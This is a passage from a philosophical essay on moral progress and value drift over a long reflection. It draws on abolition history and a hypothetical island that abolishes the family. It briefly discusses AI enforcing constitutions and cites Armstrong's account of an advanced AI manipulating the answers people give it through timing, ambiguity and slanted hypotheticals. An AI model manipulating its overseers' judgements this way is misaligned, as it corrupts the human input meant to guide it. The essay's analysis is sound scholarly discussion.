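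She has argued that moral argument alone did little to change slaveholders' minds. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to equality before God, and slaveholders denied that these principles ruled out slavery. Looking for reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favour the abolitionists, because both sides shared many authoritarian, biblical and racist premises. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes how Christians had long seen slavery as a tolerable evil. As some Protestants attacked it more forcefully, others began to defend it as an ideal. So some slaveholders' views were moving away from modern ones at the height of the debate.

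On Anderson's account, protest and resistance forced people to consider objections they had been able to ignore. Emancipation then tested slaveholders' predictions. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour after slavery. In Jamaica, many freed people left the plantations to farm their own plots, and sugar production fell. Planters called this a failure, but those growing their own food had good reason to disagree. Anderson argues that freed people's struggles over the terms of their work helped shape what others understood by freedom.

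Her method therefore depends on who interprets the results. She thinks experiments are more likely to correct biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. A slaveholder would have rejected that condition, but people can accept it without first settling whether slavery is wrong, as with the fugitives' testimony in Philadelphia. A more serious problem is that one well-chosen case can't show how often contention leads to better norms.

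The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* distinguishes *teleological* accounts, in which history has a goal of its own, from accounts in which it does not. Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) gives a non-teleological account. People make progress by solving problems, much as medicine can improve without approaching a state of perfect health. Moral problems usually come to light because somebody complains. Kitcher thinks people should then look for a solution in a well-informed discussion that includes everyone affected and in which they take each other's interests seriously. Abolition, for example, solved a problem that enslaved people had complained about all along.

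This partly avoids the hindsight problem, because historians can ask whether a change answered a complaint people were making at the time. But a society could get rid of a problem by raising people who don't mind it. On the island in year 500, nobody complains about the loss of the family because nobody has ever had one. Islanders who follow Kitcher would have to look for complaints that no living person would think of making.

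In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that humans evolved to extend or withdraw moral concern for outsiders depending on their surroundings. Where disease, violence or scarcity makes outsiders seem dangerous, people tend to develop moralities that exclude them, whereas people in secure societies with good institutions can be more inclusive. A demagogue can therefore undo progress by persuading people that outsiders threaten them, even if the threat is imaginary.

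Huemer considers a similar explanation and objects that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but not at all liberal. Buchanan and Powell could reply that aristocrats still lived with plague and frequent wars, and that security isn't enough without the right institutions. Their theory is encouraging for a long reflection, which would begin by making humanity safe. But it mainly concerns whom people care about, so the islanders couldn't use it to decide whether parents should love their own children more than other people's.

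### Whether abolition had to happen

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that slavery could easily have survived much longer. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who thinks the British campaign against slavery grew out of unusual circumstances. Before the American Revolution, few people in Britain apart from some Quakers had thought of organising against slavery. Losing the war made Britons anxious about their country's moral standing, and opposing the slave trade became a way to restore it.

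Seymour Drescher found that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament banned it in 1807, which counts against the older view that Britain abolished slavery because the colonial sugar trade was becoming less important to its economy. People in Manchester profited from the slave trade but signed petitions against it in large numbers. When Parliament ended slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it promised slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The Netherlands was also a rich trading nation but had no comparable antislavery movement.

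This is good evidence that economic interests didn't make abolition inevitable. It doesn't show that moral progress was unlikely, because people may act against their own interests for good moral reasons. MacAskill's case is stronger when we consider how long abolition took. The historian Robert Fogel, quoted in a Sentience Institute report on the British movement, says slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years". There were isolated critics, but even Aristotle, who thought carefully about ethics, saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves.

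However, several societies turned against slavery at about the same time. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, Pennsylvania began to phase it out in 1780, and France abolished it in its colonies in 1794. Enslaved people in Haiti fought for their freedom and founded an independent state in 1804. They had never needed persuading that slavery was wrong, and would presumably have kept resisting even if the British campaign had failed. Animal Charity Evaluators reports a consensus among historians that the threat of uprisings did little to bring about Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade. But a later uprising in Demerara, now part of Guyana, eventually made the British more favourable to emancipation.

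Huemer also objects to explaining each country's abolition separately. Abraham Lincoln had military reasons to free slaves during the American Civil War, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if every other country also had its own local reason.

The abolition of slavery in many countries is less of a coincidence if they influenced each other. According to the Sentience Institute, the British movement set off successful movements around the world. Britain also used force, and Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850 after British warships attacked slave ships in its harbours. As in an informational cascade, the later abolitions then add little to the evidence from the first few. Even the early cases weren't independent, since Quakers and other campaigners wrote to each other across the Atlantic.

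So it remains unclear how likely abolition was. But abolition could be progress even if it was contingent, just as a scientist can make a real discovery by accident. Contingency matters because a society might reflect for a very long time without the luck it needs to make progress. If Fogel is right, slavery went almost unchallenged for six times as long as the islanders' whole period of reflection.

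### Those who lost moral standing

People who think that moral concern keeps expanding may be overlooking the beings that have lost it. The essayist Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that modern societies have excluded many beings that their ancestors considered important, often by denying that they exist. Ancient Greek cities consulted the gods on matters of state and respected the gods' property, whereas even believers today rarely let a sacred place stop a profitable building project. Medieval courts tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them. Infanticide and abortion have been normal in some periods and crimes in others, which looks more like a cycle or a random walk than a trend.

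Some of these changes are in factual beliefs. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that nobody would call a man humane for no longer setting mousetraps if he thought his house had no mice. Similarly, people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in witches haven't necessarily become more merciful. The same reasoning makes the loss of the gods less troubling, at least among atheists.

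The objection that the excluded beings never existed doesn't apply to the dead. *The moral circle is not a circle* includes them in its summary of Gwern's examples of a narrowing circle, since people now ignore their ancestors' wills, forget their names and even dig them up. The essay also argues that factory farming probably didn't narrow the circle in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside it. That may be right about attitudes, but factory farming has still made the animals worse off.

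Gwern also suspects that some apparent mercy is just a result of safety. The United States hasn't executed anyone for treason in decades, perhaps because no traitor could now expose the country to invasion. If so, this mercy might disappear in a serious war, as Buchanan and Powell would predict.

The persecutions of the twentieth century are much clearer cases of regress. By 1871, Jews had equal civil rights throughout the new German Empire. In 1935, the Nuremberg Laws took away their citizenship, and by 1945 the Nazis and their collaborators had murdered about six million European Jews. This happened in a country with some of the world's best universities. In the early 1930s, the Soviet government deported nearly two million people from peasant families it called kulaks, a class that was bound to disappear according to the government's theory of history. The political theorist Jacob Levy,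 quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, warns that people have used the idea of a right side of history to justify such horrors.

Regress on this scale is compatible with a long-run trend towards better values, but it shows that neither education nor an earlier victory guarantees that a group will keep its rights. Luck may also make the trend look smoother than it should. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes that the claimed decline in violence would look very different if the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended in nuclear war.

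### What observers could look for in the record

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, suggests testing for moral progress by surveying the values of many cultures over centuries or millennia. If societies tend to improve, some values should be *magnetic*, meaning that societies that hold them rarely abandon them for long and societies with very different values gradually move toward them. If values follow a random walk, no value should be hard to abandon, and trends should be temporary and differ in direction across cultures.

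Researchers would have to avoid using their own values as the target. They could split the historical record in half, note which way each value moved in the first half, and check whether it kept moving that way in the second. In a random walk, about half would. If researchers tracked 26 independent values, 20 or more would keep going by chance in only about 1 in 200 such records. Values that tend to move together would provide weaker evidence.

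A lasting trend still wouldn't show whether values had progressed or merely drifted under a steady pressure, such as longer working hours. A value might also be magnetic because the state imprisons anyone who questions it. Researchers would therefore also need to study how the changes happened.

| What the record shows | Why it suggests progress | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Societies with little contact make the same change | They may have found the same reasons | They share a bias or face the same pressure |
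| The change follows new evidence or testimony | People may have learned something | Campaigners chose misleading evidence |
| People accept the change at a cost to themselves | Self-interest is a less likely cause | They gain status, or fear punishment |
| Critics can still speak, but few people change back | The new norm survives criticism | Critics no longer know the best arguments |
| Those who lose standing get a hearing | People considered the case against the change | The hearing was only for show |

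British abolition does fairly well by these standards. It followed testimony about conditions on slave ships, taxpayers bore a large cost, and slave owners had plenty of opportunity to defend themselves. It does worst on independence, because the countries that abolished slavery were in close contact.

On the island, observers would have more reason to regard the end of the family as progress if the assembly had considered good evidence and heard from parents who wanted to keep their children. They would have to look for records of that testimony early in the archive, because no such parents were left by year 500.

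## Safeguards that tie reflection to its starting point

If the founders had been emulations, the islanders could have stored copies of some of those parents' minds in year 0 and run them in year 500. A mother restored this way would remember putting her children to bed the night before, and she could tell the assembly what she thought of an island without families.

A saved mind like hers is one kind of *anchor*, which is a record, copy or rule from the start of reflection that people use to check later values. Without an anchor, people can judge the change in their values only by the new values it produced. In the earlier model of drift, a society that kept looking back to its founders stayed fairly close to their values, unless its reading of their charter drifted too. A revived founder can object when people misread the charter.

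### Reviving the founders

Forethought's essay on path dependence describes how AI could make this work, drawing on "AGI and Lock-in" by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Suppose a government wants a constitution to stay in force indefinitely. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and keeps copies in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all. Later versions of the AI will learn and change, so officials reload the original to check that these versions still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the US Constitution, rather than having the Supreme Court interpret it.

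Founders saved to act as judges might disagree with one another. In 1791, less than three years after the US Constitution was adopted, Hamilton argued that it allowed Congress to create a national bank, and Madison argued that it didn't. Founders who want to leave a judge behind would have to save several people and decide what happens when those people disagree.

It is also easier to check an AI that enforces a fixed text than to judge reflection, because any change in the AI's goal is a fault. But reflection is supposed to change people's values, so the islanders learn little when the mother tells them she disagrees. They need to know whether she would still disagree if she knew what they know.

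That is hard to find out, because she may not understand what they are asking her to judge. After five centuries of argument, the islanders will have concepts she lacks, just as galaxy Joe had concepts the original Joe couldn't grasp. They could teach her, but each year of lessons might make her more like them. If she approved after twenty years in their schools, they would learn little more than they would by asking each other.

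They could learn more by reviving many copies and teaching each a different amount. Suppose most copies accept the end of the family after a week of reading about children's health. That would be a short distance in Yudkowsky's sense, and good evidence that the founders would have agreed. If the copies accept it only after years of living beside the nurseries, they may just have got used to the nurseries.

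Someone also has to brief her, and could slant the briefing. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an advanced AI could manipulate the answers it gets from people. It could ask when they are tired, use ambiguous words, or choose hypothetical cases, such as trolley problems, that steer them toward a particular answer.

The islanders could do the same to the mother, and they could start again with a fresh copy whenever an attempt failed. Suppose a slanted briefing has a 5% chance of getting her to approve something she ought to reject. If the assembly tries a different slanted briefing on each of fifty fresh copies, the chance that at least one approves is 92%. So the islanders should publish the result of every revival, and opponents of the change should write part of the briefing.

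Even an honest revival might be cruel. The mother would wake to learn that her children had died centuries ago, answer some questions, and perhaps then be deleted. If emulations matter morally, the founders would have to ask whether it would be right to do this even to a volunteer.

### Resets and stored goals

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes a way to prevent values from changing. An organisation saves an emulation, then tests copies of it in staged situations and inspects their software until it has a clear picture of their loyalties. It then runs as many copies as it needs. Each copy consents to being deleted after a limited time, before its experiences can change its values, and a fresh copy of the saved emulation replaces it.

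Shulman thinks some people would accept this. In a survey he cites, philosophers were almost evenly divided on whether a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who believes she would survive might think deletion is no worse than forgetting a night out.

Resets would be most useful for people who enforce rules, such as police officers and inspectors. Two hostile countries could admit each other's inspectors, because regular resets would erase any military secrets the inspectors learned. But a reset preserves bad values as well as good ones. Shulman points out that identical loyal copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime.

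Resets work less well for people who are supposed to be reflecting, because they need to learn. Suppose a founder works on moral questions for a day and leaves notes for the fresh copy who replaces her the next morning. Each copy starts with the same character, but the notes change, so the drift would build up in them instead. She trusts the notes because she wrote them, and after 10,000 days she would inherit a conclusion whose history she couldn't check in a day.

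Revivals and resets also require the saved copy to stay intact. Suppose it takes up 10¹⁵ bits, and each bit has a 1 in 100 billion chance per day of flipping, roughly the rate for ordinary computer memory. Over 10,000 years, more than 36 billion bits would flip. If engineers keep three copies, compare them every day, and correct each bit to match the majority, they should expect about one uncorrected error in the whole period. With five copies, the chance of even one uncorrected error is about 1 in 27 billion. These figures assume errors are independent, but a software fault or a saboteur could damage every copy at once.

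So the founders could probably preserve the data, but it is less clear what they should store. An AI that kept its goals in a separate file could learn freely while the file stayed the same, although it might come to interpret the file differently. Human values can't be separated from the rest of the person in this way, so the founders would have to save the whole person, including her prejudices and factual mistakes.

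### Small steps with a fixed limit

People could also stay connected to their starting values by changing slowly. They would first fix the most obvious problems, such as the danger of war or a lack of time to think. Once this had made them slightly wiser, they would choose the next improvement, so nobody would have to design a perfect process at the start.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify such a process in advance. *Indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI a goal by describing how someone would work out what is good, rather than by listing good things. As far as Christiano knew, his proposal was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it would solve the problem of controlling AI.

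In the proposal, a simulated person reflects in a specified environment. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every decision about what to simulate, such as whether to include a sense of touch, is also a decision about what matters in moral thinking. Over hundreds of subjective years of reflection, these decisions could strongly affect the person's conclusions.

Small steps give people a chance to notice a bad choice and correct it. But even the early steps involve value judgements. If the islanders begin by putting the calmest people in charge of the assembly, those people will choose the next step. Small steps also help less once people have fixed the obvious problems, because the questions they found hardest remain.

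Small changes can also add up to a large one, as they did for murder-Gandhi. Suppose we can measure a woman's values on a scale. Each version of her accepts a further shift of up to 1 unit, and her starting self would accept a total shift of 5. Ten approved steps of 1 unit in the same direction move her 10 units, twice as far as her starting self would have allowed.

If each step went up or down at random, she would have an 11% chance of being more than 5 units from where she started after 10 steps, and a 62% chance after 100. So the risk is greatest when something keeps pushing her the same way, but a long enough reflection is risky even without a push.

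She needs a second rule that refers to her starting point. If $v_t$ is her position after *t* steps, the two rules are:

$|v_{t+1} - v_t| \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |v_{t+1} - v_0| \le 5$

The second rule stops her at 5 units, but only if $v_0$ stays fixed. If she may reset $v_0$ to her current position whenever she reaches the limit, she can move another 5 units each time.

Real values don't lie on a scale, so people would argue about how far their values had moved. The islanders could describe the end of the family as one enormous change or as fifty modest reforms of childcare. They might also think the change was smaller than the founders would, because they no longer cared much about what had been lost.

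The limit also assumes that the starting self knows how far it is safe to go. If the best values are 8 units away, she will never reach them. She could reduce this problem by treating the limit as a point where she must stop and investigate. A revived copy of her starting self could then question her before she went further.

### Protecting firm convictions

A limit on total change treats every value alike. Someone could instead protect the convictions she is sure of and let reflection change only the rest, as the woman in the earlier case did with her concern for animals.

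In the trolley example, accepting claims in different orders led to three different endpoints. If the reasoner protects her belief that pushing the man is wrong, only two are possible. If she also protects her belief that diverting the trolley is permissible, only one is left, and she must conclude that the cases differ. Protection therefore reduces path dependence by forcing her to give up unprotected beliefs, even if she has better reasons for them.

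Tying reflection to its starting convictions also protects mistakes. If a founder has 20 firm convictions, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%, so she will probably protect at least one error for as long as she reflects.

A conviction that deserves 95% confidence already has some protection, because evidence would have to be 19 times more likely if she were wrong than if she were right to bring her down to even odds. Refusing to reconsider adds protection only if she expects to misjudge the evidence. That fear is reasonable if she is about to enter the bliss machine or talk to a brilliant manipulator, but less so if she is about to read court records.

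What she protects also matters. The planter could still have turned against slavery if he had protected his general belief that a decent man doesn't hurt people who have done him no harm, but not if he had protected his belief that slavery was acceptable. This suggests protecting general principles and leaving beliefs about particular institutions open to revision. But general principles may be too loose to preserve what people care about. If the founders had protected the principle that every child should be loved, the islanders would have said that the nurseries honoured it.

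Another option is for the people who begin the reflection to settle questions about values early and leave technical ones to their later selves. They understand the pressures on themselves better than those on people centuries away, and they hold their own values, which their later selves may not. However, they would have to answer the hardest questions when they knew least. And if ordinary life is about to change people's values anyway, a carefully designed setting for reflection might distort those values less than ordinary life would.

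### Veto, explanation or delay

Parfit's young Russian used a legal document to bind his later self. Societies do something similar with constitutions, and AI could make such rules much harder to escape. MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and ensure that all their military and police AIs obey it. He thinks both would probably want some such treaties to avoid the losses of war, though not necessarily permanent ones.

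The main objection is that a binding rule preserves its writers' errors. Suppose Britain had preserved a panel of respectable citizens from 1700 and given it a veto over later moral changes. The panel would probably have blocked the ban on the slave trade in 1807 and emancipation in 1833, and it might still be blocking them. If Fogel is right that slavery went uncriticised for 3,000 years, choosing an earlier panel wouldn't have helped.

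Including enslaved people might not have helped either. They far outnumbered free people in Jamaica, but Britain's population would have outvoted them. A panel that decides by majority does little to protect people the majority is willing to mistreat.

A saved panel can still be useful without a veto. Later people could be required to explain a proposed change to it, answer its objections and publish the exchange before making the decision themselves. Or an objection from the panel could trigger a delay, after which people vote again.

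| Power | Errors it can prevent | Errors it can miss | Likely effect on abolition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Any change the starting selves recognise and reject | Mistakes they already make | Blocks it |
| Duty to explain | Changes that nobody decided on or can defend | Clever rationalisations | Abolitionists have to answer objections, then go ahead |
| Delay | Panics, fads and short-lived persuasion | Slow drift and lasting capture | It happens later |

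A duty to explain works best against unnoticed drift. If longer working hours had worn away the bond between parents and children, the islanders would have had to notice this and say whether they wanted it. The published objections would also give later dissenters arguments they might otherwise never have heard. But the choice-blindness experiments found that people can argue coherently for positions they never took, so a good explanation doesn't show that a change had good causes.

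Delay works best against influences that fade, and much less well against habits that each generation picks up from the last. Most of the effect of the AI persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, for example, had worn off within ten months.

Delay can also do great harm when the present state of affairs is bad, so it isn't always the cautious choice. The US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any earlier amendment to that clause. Congress's ban took effect on the first day allowed. A veto would have been worse than this delay, but in the twenty years after delegates wrote the clause, traders brought in tens of thousands more enslaved Africans.

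A veto can still be worthwhile if bad changes are much worse than missed improvements. Suppose that out of 100 proposed changes, 60 are improvements and 40 are corruptions, and that a saved panel rejects 70% of the improvements and 90% of the corruptions. It then blocks 42 improvements and 36 corruptions. That looks like a bad result for changes people can undo. It looks better for irreversible changes, such as a redesign that would leave everyone unable to reconsider, because people can still make a missed improvement later if they can persuade the panel.

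The founders could therefore limit the veto to irreversible changes, and require an explanation and perhaps a short delay for other changes. Such a veto wouldn't have covered the abolition of slavery, which could be reversed. France ended slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802.

People would still disagree about which changes are irreversible, and anyone who disliked a change would have a motive to call it irreversible. Some changes also become harder to reverse over time. When the islanders first abolish the family, any couple could in principle take their child home. Eighty years later, hardly anyone remembers how families lived. Even without a veto, a saved mother could help keep the option open by showing couples who wanted to raise their own children how to do it.

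## Safeguards that use independent groups and control exposure to ideas

A saved mother could show the islanders how far their values had moved since year 0, but not whether reading the same books in a different order would have led them to different values. The founders would have needed more than one island to find that out.

### Running several reflections at once

Suppose the founders settle several islands with people who have similar values. Every island gets the same library, but the rooms open in a different order on different islands, so some islanders read about inheritance first and others about the family. The islands have no contact for 500 years, and then their inhabitants compare conclusions, much as researchers compared separate "worlds" of music listeners.

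If the islands disagree about the family, the reason may be the reading order or luck. Suppose there are six islands, three with each reading order, and three of the six abolish the family. There are 20 possible sets of three islands that could abolish it, and two of those sets match the reading order perfectly. Luck alone would therefore produce a perfect match one time in ten. With ten islands, five with each order and five that abolish the family, it would do so only one time in 126.

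When people on different islands disagree, they can search their archives for the point where their histories separated. If the islanders were emulations, researchers could restart copies of them from that point and change one book at a time. In the meantime, the islanders could avoid irreversible action on questions that still divide them.

Agreement between groups is harder to interpret. Suppose each of five groups has a 20% chance of being corrupted, and that all sound groups reach one conclusion while all corrupted groups reach another. If the groups fail independently, the chance that at least three are corrupted is about 6%, so following the majority is much safer than trusting one group.

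Now suppose the library contains an idea that human minds find irresistible, and that there is a 15% chance it takes over all five islands. If it doesn't, each island has about a 6% chance of going wrong by itself, so each island's total risk is still 20%. The chance that most of the islands are corrupted is then about 15%. Adding islands hardly helps, because the chance that the shared idea takes over all of them would still be 15%.

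| | Independent failures | Shared attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given island is corrupt | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that most of the five are corrupt | 6% | 15% |
| Chance that a unanimous verdict is corrupt | 0.1% | 19% |
| Chance that the majority in a 4–1 split is corrupt | 1.5% | 0.02% |

A unanimous verdict is almost certainly sound if the islands fail independently, but if they share an attractor, it is hardly more trustworthy than the verdict of one island. In that case, a single dissenting island would be more reassuring than unanimity, because it would show that the idea hadn't taken over everywhere. The founders should therefore be wary of treating unanimity as proof, but they shouldn't rely on the last row of the table either, because real attractors might take over four islands and miss the fifth.

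The founders also have to choose whether the islands should start out alike or different. Similar islands are best for measuring the effect of reading order, since little else differs between them. But people who are alike probably share weaknesses, so to catch shared errors the founders would want islands that differ in culture, temperament and methods of argument. Those islands would also disagree for harmless reasons, which would make their disagreements harder to interpret.

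Separate groups may also find it hard to come back together. After 500 years, one island may have decided to conquer the others, or to convert them by trickery, and it would have good reason to hide its plan. The islands could open their archives to each other, or send people to live in a new town with settlers from all five. If the groups had left for distant galaxies instead, they might never be able to compare their conclusions.

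### Keeping rival views alive

A single society can get some of the same protection if its members don't all give up a view at once. Some doctors had suspected since 1875 that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the responsible bacteria poorly. After his study, nearly everyone worked on stomach acid instead. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, and the authorities fined him. The theory revived only after Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979 and his colleague Barry Marshall drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics.

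Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, tells this story and argues that it could have happened without anyone behaving badly. In his model, a community of reasonable scientists can make the same mistake. They choose between two methods, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every scientist tries whichever method currently looks better to them 1,000 times, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether everyone has settled on the better method.

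Communities in which each scientist heard from only two others did better than communities in which everyone heard from everyone. In a fully connected community, an unlucky run of results can lead everyone to drop the better method. They then stop collecting evidence about it, so they may never discover their mistake. This can happen even though the scientists share all their evidence, unlike people in an informational cascade.

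The islanders are in much the same position. Once every household uses the nurseries, nobody learns anything new about how children do in families. If a few villages kept raising children in families, the islanders would continue to get that evidence.

Stubbornness, like isolation, can keep a community from settling on an answer too early. When Zollman gave the scientists very strong initial opinions, the fully connected community became the most reliable, because nobody gave up early and everyone eventually saw the evidence. But stubborn scientists who also heard from few colleagues often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. He concludes that a community needs *transient* diversity, which lasts long enough for its members to test the alternatives and then ends.

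*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many seemingly different things that help teams work in this way, including people's reluctance to change their habits, mistakes in communication and sparse social networks. The case for keeping people apart is weaker. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran an earlier version of Zollman's model with many other settings and found that sparse networks helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two methods were almost equally good. Otherwise, keeping people apart just slowed them down. A community that finds a question hard might therefore do better to recruit more researchers or collect more data.

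Moral questions may well be hard in this sense, since a society can try only a few ways of life and the results are ambiguous. But the scientists in these models can see whether a method has succeeded. Islanders who compare nurseries with families can count illnesses, but they may disagree about whether a calm, detached child is a success. So the models are a better guide to the factual side of moral disagreements than to disagreements about what is good.

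A *moral parliament* is a way to keep rival moral views alive without separating the people who hold them. Each view has delegates, who bargain and vote on what to do. Suppose 10% of the delegates care most about animals. They might lose every vote under simple majority rule, but if delegates can trade votes, they could support other delegates' school plans in exchange for a ban on cruel farming.

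The parliament's founders would have to decide how many seats each view gets. If seats follow current opinion, a view that becomes unpopular loses its delegates just when it needs protection. Guaranteeing every view two seats out of 100 would prevent this, but it would also protect vicious views, and a faction could hold 20 seats by splitting into ten. People might also disagree about the voting rules, but they could still agree to reject some, such as a rule under which everyone loses badly.

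MacAskill wants society as a whole to stay open in a similar way. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* summarises his case for a *morally exploratory* world, which keeps its options open and avoids value lock-in. He sees world government and early space settlement as possible dangers, the latter because the first settlers' rules might decide who gets access to other planets. He thinks a viatopia would plausibly be a society where the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully.

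Such a society would need to stop any group from taking over, so it would have to make at least a few of its rules very hard to change. MacAskill accepts something like this. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that if lock-in is inevitable, people should push for open-minded and exploratory values. But openness is a controversial value, and later generations might regret it. Crooked Timber criticizes MacAskill for paying too little attention to conscience. A devout village might want the freedom to live by its faith without wanting to explore alternatives. It would add to the world's variety, but only if the rest of the world didn't require everyone to be exploratory.

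### Sending explorers ahead

Some ideas may be dangerous enough that a society wouldn't want everyone to hear them at once. In one thought experiment, a ghostly version of a person has unlimited time, can go anywhere, and can make copies of itself to build a civilisation. When one copy wants to try a risky idea or redesign part of its mind, a crowd of others supports it and watches for signs that it has gone badly wrong.

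The watchers need a way to learn what the explorer found without being corrupted by the same ideas. In one proposal, a supervisor locks many copies in a secure room, where they follow a risky line of thought and write down their conclusion. The supervisor reads it only if every copy passes a lie-detector test while saying that they found nothing dangerous. The copies would live comfortably inside a simulation, though they might never be able to affect anything outside it.

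Suppose ten explorers examine a corrupting idea, and each has an independent 30% chance of recognising the danger. The chance that at least one recognises it is 97%, so a rule that all ten must approve an idea looks very safe. But if each explorer also has an independent 3% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound idea, the rule will block about a quarter of sound ideas.

Ten copies of one person, however, are unlikely to be independent. If the idea convinces everyone who understands it, all ten will sincerely say that it is safe, and a lie detector won't reveal if they are mistaken. The supervisor could ask questions that don't depend on the explorers' opinion of the idea, such as whether they still want to hear from its critics and can still explain the objections to it. If they fail on both counts, their sincerity is not good evidence that the idea is safe.

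A supervisor who reads only the explorers' conclusion is protected from a seductive argument, but she also can't check it. If the explorers report that parents should not love their own children more than other children, she has to either trust them or read the argument herself and risk being swayed by it.

### What a filter costs

Most societies that try to control dangerous ideas use a simpler method than a locked room of copies. Suppose a panel on the island reads every new book and decides which ones to release. Of 100 books, 90 are sound and 10 would corrupt their readers. The panel stops 9 of the corrupting books, but it also wrongly stops 18 of the sound ones.

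The panel therefore blocks 9 corrupting ideas and 18 sound ones. The public gets 72 sound ideas and one corrupting one, so the share of corrupting ideas falls from 10% to about 1.4%. The panel is worth having if a corrupting idea does more than twice as much harm as the loss of a sound one. But if only one idea in 100 is corrupting, the same panel blocks 22 sound ideas for every corrupting one, so a corrupting idea would have to do more than 22 times as much harm to justify the panel.

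A filter may be most useful over very long periods. The woman who heard 20 new arguments a year for 1,000 years had an 86% chance of meeting one that was wrong but irresistible to her. A panel as accurate as the island's would reduce that chance to 18%, but it would also make her miss about 4,000 sound arguments.

Those 4,000 might include the ones she most needed, because a panel is more likely to stop ideas that shock it, and the arguments that correct a society's worst mistakes are often shocking. In 1835, a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist pamphlets taken from the post office, and the US Postmaster General then let Southern postmasters hold back similar mail. The mob and the postmasters thought they were protecting their communities from dangerous agitation. The Virginia planter heard the fugitives only because he left home.

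Filters on experience have a similar drawback. The writer Christopher Hitchens thought that waterboarding, which simulates drowning, was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners. He then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. He must already have known it was very unpleasant, since interrogators used it for that reason. A rule against distressing experiences would have spared him the distress, but he would probably have kept his old opinion.

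The panel's accuracy is also hard to measure, because if nobody reads a blocked book, nobody finds out that it was sound. Zollman's scientists likewise learned nothing about a method they had abandoned. The panel could release a random sample of blocked books to a few volunteers and see how the books affected them. If the figures above are right, volunteers who tested nine of the 27 blocked ideas would find about six sound ones. The volunteers would be taking a real risk, but without them the panel could go on believing that it rarely made mistakes.

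The islanders could also control how people encounter an idea instead of banning it. They could publish a persuasive book together with the best reply, let a small town read it a few years before everyone else, or forbid anyone from making a permanent commitment within a year of reading it. These measures would not stop an idea that captures people for life, but they would help with ideas that are persuasive only when people hear one side, or only for a while. They would also lose far fewer sound ideas than banning ideas outright.

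### Separating deliberation from competition

People also change their values to win. Suppose two rival towns on the island both want to think about how to live, but each fears that the other will use the time to build a larger army. People who are good at fighting will rise to power, and ideas that help a town fight will spread. After a century, neither town will be asking the questions about how to live that it set out to ask.

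The towns could agree to stop competing while they think, but this would be very hard to enforce, because even ordinary economic growth could give one of them an advantage later. Another proposal is to *decouple* deliberation from competition. AIs that reliably did what their towns wanted could earn the money, run the defences and win the arguments over territory, while the people stayed safe and thought slowly. When the people had a clearer idea of what they wanted, they would tell their AIs how to use whatever the AIs had gained.

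Persuasion doesn't belong clearly to either side of this divide. People need to talk to each other to learn and settle their differences, but every conversation is also an opportunity to manipulate. Talking gives each town a reason to become cleverer faster than the other, but if the towns stop, they lose each other's criticism. A town's AI will also meet situations its people never considered, such as an offer to merge the two towns' defences permanently. It would then have to ask them what they want, and the competition would again affect their discussions.

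The balance of power could also shift while the towns deliberate. At the start, neither town knows which will end up stronger, so both have a reason to promise to treat the loser fairly. If they deliberate slowly while their AIs compete quickly, one town may be far ahead before they agree on anything, and will no longer have that reason. They could promise early on not to look at who is winning until they have reached a fuller agreement.

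Removing competition altogether is also risky, because competition weeds out some bad ways of thinking. A town whose assembly made constant mistakes about farming would normally get poorer and lose people to its neighbour. If AIs guaranteed its wealth, it could keep making them forever. Some sceptics suspect that people have deliberated as well as they have only because competition forced them to, which is close to Hanson's worry about cultural drift. One supporter of decoupling guesses that we would lose about 20% of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation, half of it through mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. A sceptic puts the loss at more than 50%. Both figures are guesses, and nobody has observed a society in these conditions.

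Shapiro (2017) makes a political version of the objection in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, arguing that democracies depend on competition between political programmes, which deliberation undermines. Shapiro adds that people with strong preferences and plenty of money can easily take over institutions meant for deliberation and use them to bargain for what they want. The islands' assemblies would be open to the same abuse, especially if a rich family could afford to send someone to every meeting for decades.

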